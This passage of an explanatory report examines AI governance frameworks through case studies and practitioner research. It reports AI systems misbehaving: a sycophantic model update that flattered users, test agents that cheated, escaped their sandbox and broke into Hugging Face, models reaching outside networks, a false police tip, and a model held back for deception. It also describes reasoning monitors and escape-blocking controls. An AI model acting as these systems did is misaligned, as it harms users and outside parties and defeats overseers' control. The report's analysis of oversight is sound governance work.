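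Uber's later changes suggest that better protection was feasible. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that raise an alarm when the driver looks away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also set up a safety department separate from the development team. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

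The case also shows how voluntary guidance worked in practice. The federal road safety regulator had invited developers of automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments. By late 2019, 16 had, although 62 had permission to test in California alone. The regulator published no evaluation of the reports, which varied considerably in detail. Uber submitted its first one after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the regulator make the reports compulsory and evaluate them.

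### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's mistake. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

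Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for the model discouraged such behaviour. Managers had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and they decided to launch it. OpenAI now describes this as "the wrong call".

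This is a case of false assurance, made worse by a question that put the burden of proof on the doubters. Like the engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers couldn't quantify their concern. The managers had plenty of data, but it mostly measured whether people liked the answers, and people can like answers that are bad for them.

The AI RMF was two years old by then. MEASURE 1.1 calls for documenting the risks that an organisation doesn't measure, so under it OpenAI would have had to record before the launch that it had no test for sycophancy. That might have given the testers' comments more weight. It might also have led to a test, since OpenAI announced within a week of the launch that it was adding some. But MANAGE 1.1 only calls for deciding whether deployment should proceed, and OpenAI did that, so the framework could easily have left the outcome unchanged.

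OpenAI's own process had no rule that bad behaviour in a model was a reason to block a launch. Its main safety tests could block one, but it used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress. After the update, it committed to adding this rule and applying it even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good.

Under such a rule, a company that cancelled every launch that felt slightly off to testers would release very little, since new versions often feel that way simply because they are different. Some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about tone and style than about anything dangerous. But the company could have delayed the update for a few days to investigate, which would have been much less disruptive than cancelling it.

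The checks after the launch worked better. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. MANAGE 2.4, which covers switching off a misbehaving system, is meant to produce this kind of response. OpenAI hasn't said how many people the update harmed and may have no way to find out.

### AI agents that escaped their tests

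In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to do well on the test, largely by cheating.

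OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The dates below come from Axios, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this wasn't clear to the leaders of the later security response |
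| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service | The security team fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it didn't know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
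| 19–21 July | Another alert led to an investigation | It traced the breach to its own agents and announced this publicly |

Barkett and colleagues mention the incident as an example of false assurance, but structural secrecy fits the events of May at least as well. One team had seen the agents communicating, but the people who led the response in July didn't understand that this was happening. The June alert, however, did reach people who were deciding whether to stop the evaluation. Better communication wouldn't have been enough there, because the staff also needed a rule for what to do when they weren't sure.

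OpenAI has since written a rule that gives responders 30 minutes to establish that one of the most severe alerts is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work. These would probably have helped, but the company didn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were also working without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. Leaving out safeguards makes a test of what a model can do more informative, because they can hold the model back. But it also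 makes the test more dangerous, so monitoring matters more.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, carried out an outside review. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. However, OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. The reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why staff had let the tests continue. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account for that, although the company says it also worked with outside advisers.

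Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluations and found that Claude models had gained access to the networks of three organisations. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations and notified everyone affected. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, according to CyberScoop, so they might never have found out without Anthropic's review.

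A later, larger search brought the number of incidents to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. GOVERN 6.1 covers risks from third parties, and a company that took it seriously would have tested the connection instead of relying on the partner's description. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human.

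In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic's own report, describes other unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

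The false tip probably did little damage, since it was marked as spam. Anthropic's delay in notifying the police is more worrying. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police complained they hadn't heard about it for months. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent that time on a false lead in a real murder case.

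Anthropic may have missed the tip in its earlier searches because it was looking for models that had escaped or had internet access by mistake. A model that works on live webpages as part of its task can do harm without escaping.

MANAGE 4.3 of the AI RMF calls for organisations to communicate incidents to affected communities but sets no deadline, so Anthropic could claim to have met it after 81 days. The framework might have prevented the tip, because a team that thought carefully about "randomly selected webpages" under MAP 1.1 should have realised that some would belong to the police or other emergency services. But it would not have required Anthropic to find the tip sooner.

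Laws may leave the same gap. The EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue about whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers to report certain serious incidents. The draft predates the public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, but the sponsors cited the breach as an example when they introduced the bill. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the duty would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

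### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

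In this case the company learned of the danger before the launch, the information reached people who could act on it, and they acted. The decision corresponds to MANAGE 1.1, though nothing suggests that OpenAI was following NIST's framework. It also fulfilled OpenAI's 2025 commitment to let bad behaviour block a launch.

It is hard to tell how much that promise mattered. OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face incident only two months earlier and had already paused some of its training. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Under that scrutiny, a release that went wrong would have done it unusual harm. Stopping also did the company limited harm, because it had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready for release in November. A company with only one product might have decided differently on the same test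 results.

Outsiders can't check how far the model fell short or whether it would have harmed anyone, which is a general problem with successful prevention. But the case counts against the view that a company judging its own product always gives in to commercial pressure.

### Ignored rules and missing rules

| Case | Earliest known warning | Would good-faith use of the AI RMF have prevented the harm? | Ignored or missing rule |
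|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice in November 2014 | Probably, but officials were hiding the problem | Ignored: the Social Security Act |
| Uber crash | Phone use by operators, from 2017 | Probably | Both: Uber barely enforced its phone rule and had no safety plan |
| Sycophantic update | Testers' comments before the launch | Perhaps | Missing: a way for testers' concerns to block a launch |
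| Hugging Face breach | An internal team's observations in late May | Probably, if OpenAI had applied it fully to tests | Mostly missing: clear rules on when to escalate a warning and stop a test |
| False police tip | None made public | Perhaps, but not the delay in reporting it | Missing: a deadline for finding and reporting incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results before the launch | OpenAI cancelled the launch | Neither: OpenAI applied its own standard |

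The most common gap is that a warning doesn't trigger a required response. The AI RMF is good at getting organisations to collect information, and in most of these cases they had enough, but it seldom specifies what they must do next. Uber could keep testing after it caught 18 operators with phones, and OpenAI could continue an evaluation after an alert. In both cases, continuing was the default, and someone would have needed a strong argument to stop.

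Testing is another weak point. The Uber car and the AI agents harmed outsiders before release. NIST intends the AI RMF to cover a system's whole life, including testing, but its main decision points concern whether to develop or deploy a system, and a team could easily assume that testing is harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a loan model running on old data, but much less safe for a car on a public road or an agent that can get onto the internet.

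A more detailed framework won't help much when an organisation ignores a rule it already has. The Robodebt officials were already required to comply with the law, and Uber's operators knew they weren't allowed to use their phones. Both cases lacked someone with the independence and power to enforce the rule. In Australia, a court eventually did so. Uber had no safety plan, and Arizona officials didn't have to find this out because the state had no process for reviewing such plans before companies tested cars on public roads.

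None of these cases clearly proves that an organisation can follow the AI RMF faithfully and still cause serious harm, because none of the organisations is known to have worked through the framework beforehand. The sycophantic update probably comes closest. OpenAI ran its tests, consulted experts, tried the model on users and made a deliberate decision to launch it, yet the model encouraged people's harmful impulses.

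## What happens when organisations put the frameworks into practice?

Companies do more to manage the risks of AI than they did in 2019, but the people who do this work often lack the time, training or authority to change a product. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with these people, who can describe their work well but usually can't tell whether it has prevented harm.

### What 161 studies of practitioners found

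The broadest evidence is the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. It examines "responsible AI", which includes frameworks like NIST's as well as company policies, checklists and software for testing fairness. The reviewers searched computing and general databases for work published between 2018 and August 2025, followed citations to find more, and kept only studies that collected evidence from practitioners. The field is young, with two of the studies dating from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

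Researchers interviewed practitioners in 106 of the studies, averaging 27 people per study. They used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

Even so, there is good evidence that practice has changed. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In more recent studies, developers mostly know about these issues, including those with no formal responsibility for them. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously than before. Because Vaast spoke to the same people both times, a change in the sample can't explain this result.

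The change is clearest in fairness testing. Many practitioners in the early studies had never done any, and the rest had often started by accident or after a public scandal. Since 2023, researchers have found companies with regular procedures and specialised staff. Some teams now look for possible bias while they are still deciding what a model should predict, the stage at which the US healthcare model went wrong.

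Record-keeping has improved too. In the early studies, teams often had no record of how they had chosen their data or measures, so they struggled to explain their results. Some companies now keep databases of the failures that users report, and the quality of their documentation counts in some practitioners' performance reviews.

People who agree to an interview about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the studies may overstate this progress. The evidence is also mostly Western, and only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place but 38% in another. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which sells AI products, though they report many findings that are unflattering to the industry.

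Most of the studies examined older predictive models rather than generative AI, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Deng and colleagues call for more research inside such companies.

### Low priority, little training and abstract guidance

More than 120 of the 161 studies, about three-quarters, mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. That figure doesn't show how common the problem is among companies, because researchers tend to ask about obstacles, and a paper counts whether one participant complained or all of them did. But the complaint appears in every period from 2019 to 2025, so it hasn't gone away as companies have hired specialists.

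Teams are often short of staff and must work to timetables set by the people building the product. Practitioners interviewed by Lancaster and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues described deadlines so tight that they could check for bias only superficially. Leaders often resist checks that would cost money or delay a launch. The hypothetical bank's analyst faced the same production pressure. These pressures are worst in start-ups. Crockett and colleagues found that people in small companies understood the value of testing for bias but had little capacity for it while their company was struggling to survive.

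More than 120 studies also found that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise to do it well. Some of the resulting mistakes make a system look safer than it is. In one of Deng's earlier studies, practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because the model can pick up much the same pattern from other information, such as people's occupations. Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists trust charts they didn't fully understand and use them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model.

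Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to justify the model. The bank's earlier fairness test on two groups of borrowers shows how this can go wrong.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate for all borrowers | 87.5% | 62.5% | 0.71 |
| Approval rate for borrowers who repaid | 93.3% | 75% | 0.80 |
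| Repayment rate among approved borrowers | 96% | 96% | 1.00 |

US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If the bank borrowed that rule, its model would fail on overall approvals, barely pass on approvals of reliable borrowers, and score perfectly on repayment. An analyst could report the perfect score either to mislead or because they don't understand how the three measures differ.

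More than 100 of the studies found that tools and guidelines were too abstract for everyday decisions about AI. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that their organisations struggled to use published guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of building a system. Most of the AI RMF's subcategories can be criticised for the same reason.

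Existing tools also concentrate on a model's outputs. They offer less help with earlier choices, such as what to predict or how to label the data, and they need a lot of adapting to suit a particular industry. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool for a specific use, industry or stage of development. One was a template for impact assessments that Bogucka and colleagues designed with developers and compliance staff, who found that it fitted both the EU AI Act and their existing way of working.

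### A lender staffed by a language model

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested the AI RMF more directly, but with simulated employees. They gave GPT-5.5, a language model, the text of the framework and asked it to respond as each of four employees of a lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner, who represents the staff closest to the system's everyday use.

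Each simulated employee had to deal with a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications. Each system presented three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too much on the system. The four roles, two systems and three problems make 24 combinations, and the researchers generated five answers for each, or 120 in all.

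A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four questions.

- Did the employee turn the framework's language into work that someone in that role could do?
- Did the answer make clear who knows about the problem, who decides and who acts?
- Would the work be useful to people at another level of the organisation?
- Would the warning reach someone with the power to act, and would that person's decision come back to the staff who must carry it out?

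The overall score was the lowest of the four, so an answer with 2, 2, 2 and 0 got 0. This is sensible because a well-written warning is of little use if it never reaches anyone who can act on it. The scoring model also judged whether the answer amounted to useful governance and, if so, whether it would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe.

All 120 answers got full marks on the first two questions. The differences appeared when the work had to reach other people.

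| Simulated role | Answers that counted as useful governance |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

The executives' higher scores were to be expected, because the scoring rewards authority. A top executive can pause a system or pay to fix it, so an answer written from that position almost automatically involves the authority to act. A system owner may notice the problem first but has to persuade somebody else to act. As Simons and Broniatowski point out, the higher scores don't mean that executives reason better about AI.

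The comparison between the two systems is more informative.

| | Loan-scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Framework fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Useful governance | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible reduction in risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Simulated staff produced useful governance about equally often for the scoring model and the assistant, but they seldom found a convincing way to reduce the risk from the assistant. A lender can adjust a scoring model's cut-off or test its error rates. With an assistant, much of the danger comes from how staff use its text, for instance if they stop reading an applicant's file because the summary sounds confident. The simulated staff could see the problem of overreliance but didn't know how to correct it. Of their 20 answers about it, seven counted as useful governance and none as plausibly reducing risk.

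These results can't show what happens in real companies. A simulated manager has no bonus that depends on a launch, no boss to please and no other work to do. The 120 answers all came from one model, so they are more like 120 drafts by the same writer than evidence from 120 firms. Another language model scored them using a method that the researchers describe as diagnostic and not validated, so a polished but impractical answer might have scored too well.

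Simons and Broniatowski argue that their test is conservative, because the simulated staff knew exactly who held which powers and real staff often don't. Their argument is partly convincing, but real managers have advantages that the simulation leaves out. A middle manager might ring an executive they have known for ten years and get a system switched off that afternoon. The researchers want to repeat the test with people, which would provide much stronger evidence.

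### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is more demanding than voluntary guidance. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a summary by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the people concerned have been notified.

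The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%), which is the minimum under the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers did in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

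These figures don't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would not have received because they did not apply. The law also gives employers a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers them. It applies only where an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

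Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score 40% of the weight in hiring decisions and the CV and interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, and doesn't need an audit as long as it never uses the score to overrule the other evidence. Applicants can't check these weights, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

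Twenty-six of the employers contacted for the study replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair. But in a companion study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

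Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because not all such software falls under the law and not every company hires in New York, but the difference is very large.

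In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

The audits also had serious weaknesses as evidence. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 50 people whose sex the employer didn't record. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected all 50 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

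Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios for which they had enough information could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there isn't enough data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor gave fake applicants random scores. Random scores will tend to be similar across groups, whatever the real tool does. Employers that use the same software can also pool their data, so a company's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. One auditor gave false assurance by declaring that tools had "passed" even though it didn't know the demographic background of most applicants.

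Enforcement was weak for at least the first two years. DCWP relied on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that an employer uses a tool is unlikely to complain about it. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the test calls auditors made about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department.

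The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department had procedures for catching these problems but didn't follow them, much as NASA's managers didn't follow their rules on reporting launch constraints.

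The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new data-analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. City & State (2026) reported in August that a follow-up audit had found progress in how city agencies govern AI but still no complete inventory of their own tools.

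Local Law 144 is narrower than the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, so its problems don't automatically apply to them. But all three let organisations make important decisions about what the rules cover. If many employers can avoid publishing an audit under a law with daily fines, companies seem unlikely to be stricter with themselves under voluntary guidance.

### How many organisations use the frameworks

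The evidence that organisations use the AI RMF is better than the evidence on how many do. Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies, by Ryan and colleagues and by Schor and colleagues, in which practitioners were building high-level frameworks, including NIST's, into their companies' procedures. Such studies show that some companies use the framework, but their participants aren't a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate the percentage across the whole economy. Simons and Broniatowski cite work by Kolo on mid-sized companies, which suggests that many organisations know about the framework but haven't adopted it.

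Even a large, careful survey of how many organisations "use" a framework would be hard to interpret, because a bank that had only copied a few headings into a policy could truthfully tick the same box as one that had applied the whole framework. Companies that sell compliance software or advice also have a commercial interest in the results of their own surveys, since they can use a high figure to suggest that everyone else is already buying or a low one to suggest an urgent need.

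Use of ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to count, because organisations can get certificates for it. But a total would still be hard to interpret, because a certificate that covers one product in one office would count the same as one that covers every AI system in a multinational bank. The total would also leave out organisations that follow the standard without paying for certification. The share of an organisation's AI systems that its certificate covers would be more useful, and customers can ask for that figure.

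### Documented benefits and the missing evidence on harm

Frameworks and similar guidance have some documented benefits. Yildirim and colleagues found that practitioners said a Google guidebook drew their attention to risks to customers that they had overlooked. Practitioners in other studies reported that free fairness software made testing much easier than when they had to write everything themselves. These benefits are self-reported, but the accounts are specific and plausible.

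Legal requirements also give staff an argument that managers listen to. In several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners won support by presenting their work as necessary for operating in a regulated market. This effect can begin before a law is in force, since companies that expect regulation often write policies and hire specialists in advance. The EU's delay of its high-risk duties could therefore be less damaging than it seems, provided companies still believe the duties will arrive. However, legal requirements may also reward symbolic compliance. Legal research on workplace discrimination found that courts sometimes treated a company's procedures as evidence of diligence even when its practices hadn't changed.

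New York's law produced information that would otherwise have stayed private, including the low ratios in many of the published audits. At least one employer also told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, although it used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because people who screen CVs can be biased too and no law requires an audit of them.

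None of this evidence shows that adopting a framework reduces harm. Deng and colleagues' review consists mostly of interviews, which record what staff do and believe. Simons and Broniatowski's figure of 22 answers out of 120 refers to risk reduction that a language model rated as plausible on paper. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor, because the published audits are too incomplete a sample.

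The effect of adopting a framework is difficult to measure even with good data. Careful organisations are probably more likely to adopt one, so a lower rate of harm among adopters might only reflect the care they already took. Counting reported incidents can also be misleading, because a framework should help an organisation notice a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose the hypothetical bank's fraud filter wrongly freezes 100 accounts a year and the bank notices 20 of them. After the bank adopts a framework, the filter wrongly freezes 60 and the bank notices 45. The bank's records would show more than twice as many errors, even though the filter wrongly froze 40% fewer accounts.

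A convincing study would measure errors in the same way at similar organisations, before and after some of them adopted a framework. For loan models, researchers would also need to know how many refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders normally can't find that out, but they could approve a small random sample of applicants they would otherwise refuse and record how many repay.

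## Which additional measures could close the gaps?

The best-supported measures take checks and decisions away from the people who want a system released. Most of the evidence for them comes from other industries, because hardly anyone has measured what they achieve in organisations that build or use AI.

### A safety team that can stop a release

Safety staff at NASA and Boeing depended on people who had a schedule to keep, and Uber's self-driving division had no safety department at all. One remedy is a safety function that reports directly to the board or chief executive and can halt a release. Barkett and colleagues add that managers under pressure to ship shouldn't be able to overrule it, and that it should also report its findings outside the company. At the hypothetical bank, the analyst who tests the loan model would no longer work for the lending division, and someone with no sales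 target would have to sign off on the launch.

NASA tried part of this after the Challenger accident, when it set up a headquarters safety office whose head reported to NASA's administrator. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up during re-entry, killing seven people. The investigation board found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, whom the programme still funded. The board recommended giving the office authority and its own funding, and moving decisions about waivers to engineers with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Creating a safety office apparently does little unless budget and authority also change hands.

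The main risk is too much caution, because a head of safety gets blamed for a harmful launch but rarely for a useful product that never came out. A company could limit this by letting a stop on a launch expire after two weeks unless the board renews it, and by having the board give written reasons either way.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that by 31 December 2026 they will form internal teams to monitor model safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, which also include a board-level review that the companies "aim" to hold by the end of January, but do not include a power to stop a release.

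### The three lines model and effective challenge

The Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model divides risk work among three groups with different loyalties. The first line is the managers who build and use a system. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. At the bank, an internal auditor might test directly for symbolic compliance by picking ten past launches and asking whether the risk team's objections changed any of them.

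The three lines of defence model is cheap to adopt for a company that already has internal auditors. But British banks used a version of it before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 a UK parliamentary commission concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", because responsibilities were blurred and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

In 2011, US bank supervisors tried to address the problem of status with guidance that called for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, enough competence and real influence. This is stricter than MEASURE 1.3 of the AI RMF, under which an assessor can be independent but have no influence.

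Many guides to AI governance were written with the 2011 guidance in mind, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April, in a joint decision with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text keeps effective challenge, which the consultancy iason summarises as independent expert review with enough authority to influence changes. It also states that a sound, accurate model can be very risky if people misuse it, and that models which depend on one another can create risks together, as the bank's fraud filter and loan model did.

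However, the new guidance has less force and a narrower scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers the bank's loan model but not a chatbot that explains refusals. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so a bank could use something like Robodebt's income averaging without treating it as a model.

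There is little direct evidence that effective challenge prevents losses. Silicon Valley Bank was subject to the 2011 guidance when it changed its model's assumptions after an unwelcome stress test.

### Appointed critics and real ones

Appointing someone to argue against each launch is cheaper than building a department, but it doesn't seem to work very well. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups containing a person who really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The real dissenters stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three versions of the role tested. The discussions were artificial and the researchers measured thinking, not accidents, so the result is only a reason to avoid relying on role-play.

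An organisation can instead support the critics it already has. Kroll and colleagues recommend rewarding "curmudgeons", people who can't help finding fault. Barkett and colleagues want safety objections to have formal standing, so that someone has to record each one, reply to it in writing and pass it up by a route that avoids the managers under pressure.

The objection must still be usable. Simons and Broniatowski write that a warning sent up an organisation must answer "so what, and now what?" for the person who receives it. The bank's analyst wrote 12 pages, which a manager cut to a paragraph. A better first page might read: "The model would refuse a quarter of reliable borrowers in group B. I recommend a two-week delay to test a lower cut-off." A manager can reply in perhaps half an hour, and an auditor can later check whether the reply addressed the objection.

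Barkett and colleagues also suggest a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines before launch that the system has failed and works out which decisions led to the failure. Because everyone has to look for faults, nobody has to risk seeming disloyal by being the only one to raise them. The exercise probably helps most against false assurance, because even a team that has had five launches without incident must describe how the sixth could go wrong.

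### Hazard analysis of the system-in-use

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), identifies dangers in how people and machines control one another. A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, or "control action", the team asks whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, it looks for what could cause each harmful case.

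In the housing council example, the loss is that a family comes to harm while waiting for a home. One control action is a caseworker's decision to override the model. The team might list as unsafe the case where the caseworker does not override a "not urgent" rating even though the file contains evidence of danger.

Possible reasons are that the screen doesn't show the letter that describes the danger, that the caseworker assumes the model has read it, or that a manager has forbidden overrides. The last reason leads the team to examine why a manager would do so. Managers receive a weekly figure for the backlog but nothing about families wrongly made to wait, so the ban looks to them like a success. The team can now add two requirements that testing the model's error rate would not have led to: caseworkers must keep the power to override, and managers must see what happened to a sample of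 the families rated "not urgent".

Kroll and colleagues think removing a hazard is better than controlling it. The council could send every file that contains a letter straight to a caseworker, so that the model never rates those files.

Engineers use STPA for aircraft and cars, and Leveson reports comparisons in which it found software and human problems that older methods missed. In 2023, Rismani and colleagues applied it to an AI image generator and found social and ethical hazards in the interactions between models, users and development teams. These studies count the hazards identified in an analysis, and it is much harder to show that the method prevented an accident. An analysis also takes trained people days or weeks, which is hard to justify for a system such as a film recommender.

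### Assurance cases

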